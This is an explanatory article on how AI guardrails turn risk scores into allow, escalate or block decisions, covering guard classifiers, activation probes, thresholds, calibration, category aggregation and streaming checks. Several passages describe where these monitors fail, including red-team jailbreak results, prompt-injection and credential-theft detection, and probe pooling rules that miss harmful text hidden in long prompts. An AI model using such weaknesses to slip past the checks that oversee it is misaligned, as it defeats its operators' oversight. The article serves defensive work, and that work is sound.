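# Risk scores as the basis of guardrail decisions

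## What a risk score is and how a guardrail acts on it

A guardrail checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or planned actions, and can allow, escalate or block each one. It works at run time and is separate from the main model's training, so an operator can add, adjust or remove it without changing the model. Many guardrails base their decisions on a risk score, a single number for how unsafe an item looks. A scorer reads the item and produces the score, and the guardrail intervenes when the score reaches a threshold.

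There are several kinds of scorer. A guard classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often a small fine-tuned language model. A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. A judge model is a general-purpose language model that assesses the item under instructions or a written policy. Pattern detectors, such as blocklists and regular expressions, return only a match or no match. An operator can also combine the outputs of several scorers into a composite score. The steps that follow are much the same for every kind of scorer.

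### From item to action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how poisonous a common pesticide is, and a guard classifier scores the prompt 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set two thresholds, 0.50 and 0.80. The guardrail allows items that score below 0.50, sends those from 0.50 up to 0.80 to a further check, and blocks those at 0.80 or above, so this prompt passes. With a single threshold, the guardrail could only allow or block an item.

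The further check may be a person. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, built a prototype that sent each of a coding agent's pending actions to a small model (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). The prototype approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a human reviewer. The further check may also be a second scorer that takes more compute. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe as its first stage and an ensemble of a probe and an external classifier as its second.

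Scoring content and acting on the score are separate jobs, and different parties often do them. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. The main model generates its answer whatever the scores are. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and to check them before showing the answer to anyone. If a developer skips that check, the scores have no effect on what users see.

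A harmless prompt can still lead to a harmful response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) notes that a harmless question about pesticide toxicity can draw a response that turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The guardrail in the example therefore scores the response too. OpenAI returns scores for a streamed response only after the full output has been generated. By then the user may have read it, unless the application holds the text back and loses the speed advantage of streaming.

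A guardrail can instead score the response as the model writes it, token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines this as a process in which, at each step, the guardrail takes the user's input and the text so far, labels the newest token safe or unsafe, and continues or blocks accordingly. Lenin and colleagues built a guard that produces a probability at every token and stops the stream if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. With scores of 0.72, 0.40, 0.81 and 0.76, it stops at the fourth token. A plain threshold of 0.70 would have stopped at the first, which may have been a brief spike.

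With streaming, the guardrail can also intervene when a response would have stayed harmless, or intervene correctly but only after the harmful part has reached the user. *FreoStream* attributes both over-refusal on sensitive but benign material and weaker protection against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to the guardrail not seeing the rest of the response. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise between scoring every token and waiting for the full response, in which the guardrail scores each finished sentence while the model writes the next and releases only sentences that pass. *SentGuard* argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions.

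A risk score assigned to a response may actually measure the risk of the prompt. In the first training set that Lenin and colleagues assembled, 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well in training without using the response. They tested for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. A guard trained on data like that first set handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

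If the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools, a guardrail can score a third thing, the tool call, before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each call in the company's coding agent and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product falls back to asking a human to approve each action. The text of a command is often not enough to judge its risk. For example, a routine upload of code to a team's private repository would be a leak if the repository were public. Anthropic therefore also gives the classifier the visibility of the destination.

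### What the number can mean

A risk score of 0.8 can mean three different things. If scores are rankings, it means only that the item ranks above one that scored 0.7. If they are probabilities, about 80% of all items scored 0.8 should be unsafe, a property called calibration. If they are severity grades, the score measures how bad the item would be if it is unsafe, not how likely it is to be unsafe.

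Probability and severity can rank the same items differently, as two invented examples show. The first is a reply that calls the user an idiot. It has a 0.95 probability of breaking the operator's harassment rule and a severity of perhaps 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. The second is a question about a toxic chemical. It most likely comes from a student, but there is a 0.15 probability that the writer wants a weapon, and the severity is 95. The insult ranks first by probability, and the question ranks first by severity. A probability threshold of 0.80 would block the insult and allow the question. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 9.5 for the insult and about 14 for the question, so the question still ranks first. But if the question's true probability is 0.05, its expected harm falls below 5 and the insult ranks first. Weighing likelihood against severity therefore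 requires both numbers, and the probability must be roughly accurate.

Commercial filters differ on which of these they use. Google's *Safety settings*, the developer guide to its Gemini API, states that the filter blocks content based on the probability of harm, not its severity. In its example, "The robot punched me" may have the higher probability of being unsafe, while a reader might find "The robot slashed me up" more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes separate probability and severity scores for every category and warns that either can be high while the other is low. In its sample of a blocked response, dangerous content scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity. Hate speech scores 0.11 for probability, graded negligible, and 0.28 for severity, graded low. Under the strictest setting, the method that uses both scores would block that response as hate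 speech, but the method that uses probability alone would not.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's category scores are probabilities. The company describes them as the model's confidence that the content falls in a category, which sounds like a probability. But a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes another version of the documentation, which adds that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, shows an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. If the score were a probability and the flag meant "more likely violent than not", the cut-off would be 0.5. One user's example is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the warning.

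Severity scales usually define each grade in writing. When Anthropic had a model re-grade coding sessions for harm, 0 meant a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Such a scale doesn't show how sure the grader is.

### Error rates, base rate and the ROC curve

However an operator interprets the score, applying a threshold to it produces right and wrong decisions, which a few standard metrics measure. The table below lists ten invented items and scores. Some of the safe items are based on cases that Lenin and colleagues list as easy to mistake for harm.

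| Item | Score | In fact | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a named person | 0.96 | unsafe | flagged | flagged |
| Request for working malware | 0.91 | unsafe | flagged | flagged |
| Security engineer asking how to patch an exploit | 0.84 | safe | flagged | flagged |
| Abusive message to a colleague | 0.72 | unsafe | passed | flagged |
| Historian asking about chemical attacks in the First World War | 0.55 | safe | passed | flagged |
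| Veiled request for a stranger's home address | 0.41 | unsafe | passed | passed |
| Nurse asking about overdose limits | 0.30 | safe | passed | passed |
| Fight scene for a novel | 0.18 | safe | passed | passed |
| Bread recipe | 0.09 | safe | passed | passed |
| Train times | 0.03 | safe | passed | passed |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. It flags two of the four unsafe items at a threshold of 0.80 (50%) and three at 0.50 (75%). The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, which is one of six at 0.80 (17%) and two of six at 0.50 (33%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, which is two of three at 0.80 (67%) and three of five at 0.50 (60%). Lowering the threshold can never reduce the true or false positive rate, but it can raise or lower precision.

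A true positive rate means little on its own, because a guardrail that blocks everything scores 100%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, while paid testers who saw the same commands in permission prompts refused 143, or 13.6%. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own study, and the testers were not working in their own code. Anthropic gives no false positive rate alongside the 89%. The closest figure in its post comes from a customer, Gusto, which had at least one block in about 10% of sessions, but that figure does not separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

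Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items that are unsafe. The base rate in the table is 40%, far higher than most services would expect. Suppose instead that one item in a thousand is unsafe and the error rates at the 0.50 threshold stay the same. Of 100,000 items, 100 are unsafe, and the guardrail flags 75 of them. It also flags a third of the 99,900 safe items, or 33,300. Precision falls from 60% to about 0.2%, even though the scorer is the same. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% leaves about 500 false alarms alongside the 75 correct flags, which raises precision to 13%. This is why developers put tight caps on the false positive rate. For its jailbreak defence, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allowed the false positive rate to increase by at most 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, and looked for the highest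 true positive rate within that and similar limits.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a guardrail's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the highest threshold, where the guardrail flags nothing, and ends at the lowest, where it flags everything. With a good scorer, the curve rises steeply at the left because the guardrail can flag most unsafe items while flagging few safe ones.

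The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes this in one number. It is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the unsafe item scores higher in 21 of them, for an AUC of 0.875. The AUC measures only ranking. Squaring every score in the table would turn 0.84 into 0.71 and change any reading of the scores as probabilities, but the order of the items and the AUC would stay the same. The AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate, so a scorer with an excellent AUC can still overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when unsafe items are rare.

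### Why keep a number at all

A guardrail either acts or doesn't, but a scorer that returns a number instead of yes or no lets the operator change the threshold for acting. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, offers some of this flexibility by labelling content as safe, controversial or unsafe. A strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose mode counts them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares the two modes by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For the largest model, the loose mode scores higher on the prompts of one public test set, ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9), and the strict mode scores higher on another, Aegis (91.4 against 76.0). The test sets define "unsafe" differently, as services do, so no single fixed boundary suits both.

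Moving the threshold only helps, however, if the score ranks items in the order the policy requires. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had annotators sort 4,000 prompts and responses into five grades of severity, then drew the line between safe and unsafe in three places, for a strict, a moderate and a loose policy. Even with a threshold fitted separately for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one. Their own model, trained to output severity from 0 to 100, fell from 84.0 to 78.3. The likely reason for the gap is that training on yes-or-no labels teaches a model to score how certain a violation is, not how severe it is. Raising the threshold then lets through doubtful cases rather than the mild ones that a looser policy is meant to allow. Part of each decline occurs because the unsafe share of test items drops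 from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one, which lowers precision for any scorer with constant error rates, but this does not explain why Qwen3Guard lost 16 points and their model 6.

A risk score also lets the operator rank cases. A review team that can read fifty items a day can take the fifty with the highest scores, whereas with only a yes-or-no flag it would have to pick at random from the flagged items. The operator can also combine scores, which can reveal cases that separate verdicts of "safe" would hide. For example, a prompt scoring 0.45 and a response scoring 0.48 both fall below a threshold of 0.50, but together they may justify a second look.

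How much weight a score can bear depends on several properties, and a scorer can have some without the others:

- Separation: unsafe items score higher than safe ones, including safe ones on the same topics and in the same vocabulary.
- Calibration: the score matches the observed frequency of unsafe items, so that the operator can set it against costs.
- Graded severity: graver items score higher than milder ones, where the policy calls for that.
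- Stability: the score keeps its meaning when the traffic, the language or the scorer itself changes (OpenAI warns that policies built on its category scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model behind them).
- Speed and cost: the score arrives in time to act on, at a price the operator can pay on every item; Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token for each of 64 simultaneous responses on a single H100 processor.

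## Scores from guard classifiers

Many guard classifiers are language models that give their verdict in a word or two. Meta researchers set the pattern in December 2023 with *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to moderate conversations. They used 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, keeping a quarter for testing. Each input contains a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the second. Both words are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the probability of the first token serves as the risk score.

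### From two words to a number

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token it could write next. To get a risk score, the guardrail's software takes the logits of the two answer tokens, ignores all the others and rescales:

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If the logit is 2.1 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe", the exponentials are about 8.17 and 1.49, so p is 8.17 / 9.66, or about 0.85. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, here 1.7, which is the log-odds of "unsafe". Logits of 12.1 and 10.4 would give the same score. Equal logits give 0.5, so a threshold of 0.50 gives the same result as always choosing the more likely of the two words. For a threshold of 0.80, the "unsafe" logit must exceed the "safe" logit by about 1.4, and for 0.975, by about 3.7.

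Mistral's current guard uses this formula with "yes" and "no" as the answer tokens. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that takes a yes-or-no question about a document, such as whether it promotes violence, and produces a score in a single pass.

Rescaling hides how much probability the two answer tokens originally had. If a badly formatted input leaves "unsafe" with a probability of 0.02 and "safe" with 0.01, the formula returns 0.67, although 97% of the probability lies on tokens that are not answers. A milder version of the problem arises when the model spreads its answer over several spellings. IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and "No" among the likeliest tokens before comparing them. With invented probabilities of 0.40 for "Yes", 0.25 for "yes" and 0.30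 for "No", the two-token formula gives 0.57 and the sum over spellings gives 0.68, so only the second exceeds a threshold of 0.60.

A guard classifier's output has the form of a probability, but it may be poorly calibrated because these classifiers tend to be overconfident. A threshold of 0.5 also doesn't make every model equally cautious. Calvi and colleagues kept their threshold at 0.5 while changing the training data. On a validation set of fine-grained harm categories, a version trained only on public data had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0%. After they added generated examples of closely related categories, precision fell to 75.9% and recall rose to 95.0%. The second version had a higher F1 score, but an operator who switched to it from the first without changing the threshold would see far more flags.

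### When only the label comes back

A program that receives only the model's text, "yes" or "no", cannot apply the formula. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, a guide for Java developers, Eisele (2026) therefore requests the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens along with each one-word answer. Log-probabilities can replace logits in the formula because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

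Without scores, items that would score 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, and the operator can neither move the threshold nor rank the cases. Classifiers are also harder to evaluate without scores. Inan and colleagues compared classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. They could not compute it for GPT-4, which returned only a label, or for Microsoft's Azure service, which returned a whole number from 0 to 6 for each category. For Azure, they instead tried each cut-off from 1 to 6 and kept the best one for each dataset.

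Many developers present their guards as outputting only labels. Calvi and colleagues compared eleven guards, including their own. Three output a score, six output a label, and two write out their reasoning before giving a label. Llama Guard 4 is among the six that output a label, even though the first Llama Guard was designed so that a score could be taken from its first token. The obstacle is often access to the logits rather than the guard's design, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its logits.

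It is harder to get a useful risk score from a guard that reasons before giving a label, because its written reasoning has usually determined the label by then. The label's probability mostly reflects how firmly the label follows from that reasoning, so even a close case can end with a near-certain label. Reasoning does seem to help accuracy. On a test of policies that Shieldstral had not seen in training, gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning guard from OpenAI, had an F1 of 94.1%, compared with 91.3% for Shieldstral. Some of that lead may come from gpt-oss-safeguard's size and detailed policy prompts.

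### One head per category

Some guard classifiers use a classification head instead of writing an answer. The head is a small network that converts the language model's internal representation of the text directly into a score. A guard with several heads can score several kinds of harm at once. When Inan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service in 2023, it returned scores for eleven categories.

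*SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a guard built at Ant Group to protect AI agents from operational threats such as prompt injection (text meant to override an agent's instructions) and credential theft. The guard processes the text once and takes the internal vector at the last token, which carries information from the whole input. It feeds this vector to five heads for user queries, or two for responses, each with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The heads resemble probes, but they use the guard's own activations rather than those of the model it protects.

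The heads work independently, so their scores need not add up to 1. For a query that tries to make an agent send out stored credentials, the team reports these scores:

| Risk domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreak | 99.83% |
| Dangerous operations and tool abuse | 98.92% |
| Sensitive information stealing | 97.45% |
| Resource abuse | 0.07% |
| Malicious code and cyberattack | 0.03% |

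One pass takes 45 to 57 milliseconds, depending on model size. The same models can also write an analysis before naming the risks, which takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds. The faster mode loses little accuracy in judging whether a query is safe. For the largest model, F1 is 96.4% with the heads and 97.0% with the written analysis.

When identifying the kind of risk, the largest model has an average precision across the five query domains of 80.9% with the heads and 90.6% with the analysis, while recall is slightly higher with the heads. The heads therefore more often flag domains that don't apply. This barely affects the overall verdict, since one correct head is enough to flag an unsafe query, but it does affect an operator who responds differently to different risks.

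A classifier can also have a high F1 score and a high false positive rate. The precision, recall and item counts published for the heads of the largest SingGuard model imply that it flags about 5% of safe items on the team's own query benchmark. On a second benchmark, adapted from public collections of attacks on agents, F1 is still 91.2%, but the same calculation gives a false positive rate of about 37%. Precision stays high despite the false alarms because two-thirds of the items are unsafe. The safe items probably resemble attacks more than ordinary traffic does, so the 37% rate does not predict the rate in a live service.

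An operator can add a category to such a guard by training one new head without changing the rest of the model. The SingGuard team also trained its heads on top of Llama Guard 3, whose own categories cover harmful content rather than attacks on agents. This raised F1 on the query benchmark by 17.6 points, according to Help Net Security's news summary, *SingGuard-NSFA*. Llama Guard 3's internal representation evidently contained information about these attacks that was missing from its "safe" or "unsafe" answer. Part of the gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the team generated its training and test data by similar methods.

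A guard that answers in words can also produce category scores, but it needs a separate run for each category. Inan and colleagues listed a single category in Llama Guard's prompt and read the score from the first token, then repeated this for the other categories. Extra heads, by contrast, add very little time to a single run. When the SingGuard team duplicated its five query heads to make 50,000, the time for its smallest model rose only from 45 to 54 milliseconds.

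### Turning category scores into one decision

The simplest way to turn a guardrail's category scores into one decision is to compare the highest score with a threshold. Inan and colleagues used the highest score as the overall score for services that report by category. SingGuard-NSFA's default rule, which flags an item if any head's score exceeds 0.5, is equivalent to comparing the highest score with 0.5.

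Taking the maximum makes false alarms accumulate, because a safe item passes only if every head scores it low. If each of k heads wrongly flags a share f of safe items, and their mistakes are independent, the overall false positive rate is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f at 0.5%, that is 2.5% for five heads and 5.4% for eleven. Real heads often wrongly flag the same items, which lowers the overall rate, though never below that of the worst head. Adding heads may therefore raise the false positive rate even if it adds almost no time. The test with 50,000 heads could not show this, because its heads were copies of the same five and made the same mistakes.

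A weighted sum multiplies each category score by a weight and adds the results. This limits the effect of a single faulty head, especially in a category with a low weight. But a high score in one category can still produce a low total if the other scores are low, and several moderate scores can add up to a high total. Overlapping categories, such as "hate" and "hate/threatening" in OpenAI's 2023 list, inflate the total further by counting the same evidence twice.

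The third method gives each category its own threshold and flags an item if any score reaches its category's threshold. The invented example below compares the three methods. The weights are 0.3 for violence, 0.2 for harassment and 0.5 for self-harm, and the separate thresholds are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.40.

| Item | In fact | Violence | Harassment | Self-harm | Maximum | Weighted sum | Separate thresholds |
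|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historian's account of a massacre | safe | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.48 | passed |
| Crude banter between friends | safe | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.20 | passed |
| Veiled request for a method of self-harm | unsafe | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 | flagged |

If the operator uses the maximum score, the threshold must be 0.55 or lower to catch the request, which also flags both safe items. The weighted sum can catch the request without flagging the banter, but it also flags the historian's account, which scores higher. Separate thresholds catch only the request, because the operator can be strict about self-harm and lenient about rude language.

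Separate thresholds also let the operator limit the overall false positive rate. If each of five heads may flag at most 0.1% of safe items, the overall rate cannot exceed 0.5%, however much their mistakes overlap. If a later stage needs a single number, the operator can divide each score by its threshold and take the largest result, and the guardrail acts when that result is 1 or above.

But each threshold needs its own evidence, and some harms, quite possibly the most serious ones, are rare in the data. Inan and colleagues had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm. If a quarter of those 89 went into the test set, it held about 22, so one more missed prompt would lower measured recall by more than four percentage points. A sample that small is a weak basis for choosing between thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50.

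When categories lead to different actions, the operator also needs a rule for items that fall into several of them. *SHIELD* (2025), a safety system for models that take both images and text, applies the most restrictive action. It blocks hate speech and redirects misinformation towards safe educational content, so it blocks an input that counts as both. Under this rule, a false positive in a strict category overrides a correct classification in a milder one, so the strictest categories need the lowest false positive rates.

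### A label in the middle

Ordered labels are finer than a yes-or-no verdict but coarser than a continuous score. The best-known example is Qwen3Guard's "controversial" tier, which an operator can treat as safe or unsafe. Little of the training data carried that label, so the Qwen team had to create those labels.

The method described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* relies on the fact that the mix of training examples shifts a classifier's boundary. The team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive. They split their data in half and used one half to train a strict model and a loose one, each with a different mix. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an item as controversial where the two disagreed. They swapped the halves to cover the rest. (The report states that the strict model received extra safe examples, which contradicts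 its own finding and looks like a slip.)

An item is therefore controversial if its label changes when the boundary moves a little. This procedure measures how close an item is to the boundary, not how harmful it is, although the report calls its tiers severity levels.

The middle label, "controversial", helps only if the operator knows whether to count it as safe or unsafe. In a test of the 4-billion-parameter model on ToxicChat, whose annotators were fairly permissive, F1 was 71.1% without the label. Counting controversial items as safe raised F1 to 80.9%, while counting them as unsafe lowered it to 66.2%. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) note in *TWGuard*, a study of guardrails for Taiwan, that the label leaves the policy decision to whoever deploys the guard.

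Three labels provide two possible cut-offs. If the operator can also read the probability of each label, they can calculate a finer score. Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 for safe, 0.45 for controversial and 0.25 for unsafe. Under the strict reading, the risk score is the sum of the last two, 0.70. Under the loose reading, it is the probability of unsafe alone, 0.25. The operator can then adjust the threshold for either score.

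### What the classifier is shown

A classifier can give the same text different scores, because the score also depends on the rest of the input, including the policy. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they sometimes removed the violated categories from the prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". A violent threat should therefore score low if the prompt lists only sexual content. Fuller instructions can also improve the ranking of items. On OpenAI's moderation test set, with the model's weights unchanged, the area under Llama Guard's precision-recall curve was 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added.

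Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral with instructions to judge strictly, moderately or leniently, and paired the same text with different questions so that the correct answer changed. They also varied the policy's wording so that paraphrasing it would matter less. Eisele runs one copy of the model behind two services, a public support desk and an internal security research tool, each with its own policy. A threshold tested under one policy may not suit the other, because changing the instructions can shift all the scores.

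The input to a classifier must also specify whether to assess the user's message or the assistant's reply. In an illustration by Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is harmless, but the answer encourages a crime. Llama Guard treats classifying messages and classifying replies as separate tasks, and only the wording of the instruction differs between them.

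Choosing how much of the conversation a classifier sees involves a trade-off. SingGuard-NSFA assesses a query alone or a response alone, so it needs no memory of earlier messages and is easy to run on many servers. But some responses look harmless without the request that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the growing exchange as the model writes each batch of tokens.

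Anthropic compared this design with its previous one in January 2026. The older system had an input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller output classifier that saw only the response. The new system used a single exchange classifier, also fine-tuned from Haiku 3.5. The researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They then paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the eight answers were detailed enough to earn at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model.

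| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older system, and its refusal rate on production traffic was also about half as high. However, the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that this difference matters little because earlier work found the classifier to be the main influence on robustness. The new system also used a larger, Haiku-sized model to read the response, which is why it needed more compute. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more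 capable classifier rather than from the added context.

The counts are also small. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally vulnerable, we would expect it to have between three and four of the 15 vulnerabilities. Under that assumption, a binomial test conditional on the total of 15 gives a roughly one in four chance of seeing two or fewer. The test also assumes that the discoveries are independent, but a tester who finds one jailbreak may well then find a variant of it. The argument that some harmful responses can only be recognised beside their prompts is at least as strong a reason to show the classifier the whole exchange as the difference between 13 and 2.

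## Scores from probes on a model's activations

A guard classifier has to read the whole conversation, although the model it protects has already read it. A probe avoids this second reading. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which carry information about that token and the text before it. A probe takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

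z = w·x + b

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant and z the logit. With three activations of 0.9, −0.4 and 1.2, weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, z is 1.0 and p is about 0.73. Developers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the guarded model.

The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model already computes x to write its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A linear probe on all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

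### From token scores to one score

A probe produces a logit at every token, but the guardrail has to act on the prompt or response as a whole. Pooling combines the logits into one, and the choice of pooling rule matters most when the harmful part of a text is short. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compares five rules. In the formulas below, z_j is the logit at token j and n is the number of tokens.

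- **Mean:** s = (z_1 + … + z_n) / n.
- **Exponential moving average (EMA), then maximum:** e_j = α·z_j + (1 − α)·e_(j−1), and s is the largest e_j. The team set α to 0.5, so each new token counts for half of the running average.
- **Attention:** s = (a_1·v_1 + … + a_n·v_n) / (a_1 + … + a_n). The probe computes two numbers from each token's activations, a value v_j (its evidence of harm) and a positive weight a_j (how much that evidence counts).
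- **MultiMax:** s = max v_1j + … + max v_Hj. Each of H heads gives every token a value, and the probe adds up the highest value from each head.
- **Maximum of rolling means:** s is the largest mean over any w consecutive tokens. The team used windows of ten tokens and weighted the tokens inside each window by attention.

Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains ten consecutive harmful tokens, each with a logit of +5, and all the others score −2. The table gives the pooled score for this prompt and for a harmless one in which one stray token scores +5. The attention row assumes that a token scoring +5 has e^5 (about 148) times the weight of one scoring −2, and the last two rows use one head and unweighted windows.

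| Pooling rule | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| EMA, then maximum | +4.99 | +1.50 |
| Attention | −1.09 | −1.90 |
| MultiMax | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | +5.00 | −1.30 |

At a threshold of 0, the mean misses the harmful passage because 9,990 ordinary tokens outweigh it. Attention also misses it, despite strongly favoring the harmful tokens. In a prompt of only 100 tokens, the same attention weights would give a score of +4.60, so a probe can learn weights that work well on short training examples but fail on long prompts. MultiMax catches the passage but also flags the stray token. The rolling mean catches the passage without flagging the stray token, but it would fail if the ten harmful tokens were scattered far apart, since no window would average more than −1.30.

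Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem. False alarms accumulate over tokens, as they do over category scores. If one harmless token in 100,000 reaches the threshold, and tokens are independent, a maximum flags about 1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens, 9.5% with 10,000 tokens, and nearly all with 900,000 tokens. In practice the rates are lower because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores.

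A probe can also read only the last token, as SingGuard-NSFA does. This works well on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes on texts of at most 512 tokens and found an average AUC of 0.952 with the last token, 0.885 with the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 with the mean. Taking the maximum works better on long answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studied the detection of false statements rather than harmful ones, found that the maximum beat probes at a fixed position by 6.8 to 21.8 AUC points on answers of up to 1,024 tokens. On one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024.

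### Short training prompts, million-token test prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to separate from harmless requests because a security engineer and an attacker may ask about the same vulnerability. The probes use activations from one layer in the middle of the model. Most probes, but not the plain linear ones, pass the activations through a small neural network before pooling them.

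The team trained on 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attacks and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. They left long prompts out of training because the activations would not fit in the accelerators' memory. The validation split, which they used to choose thresholds and the best of 100 training runs, contained short attacks and ordinary short prompts. The test split added several kinds of prompt:

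- "hard negatives", meaning harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked;
- conversations of several turns, some harmful and some not;
- long prompts, made by joining a short request to whole code repositories, with the harmless ones averaging over 900,000 tokens;
- known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

No prompt appeared in more than one split. Even the ordinary short prompts differed: those for validation had nothing to do with coding, and those for testing were all about coding. (An appendix also lists long prompts under validation, which contradicts the main description. If the team did use them to set thresholds, the test was easier than it appears.)

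The researchers compared scorers by a weighted average of their error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The table shows this overall test error alongside the results for long prompts.

| Scorer | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
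| Linear probe, EMA then maximum | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 2.21% |
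| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |

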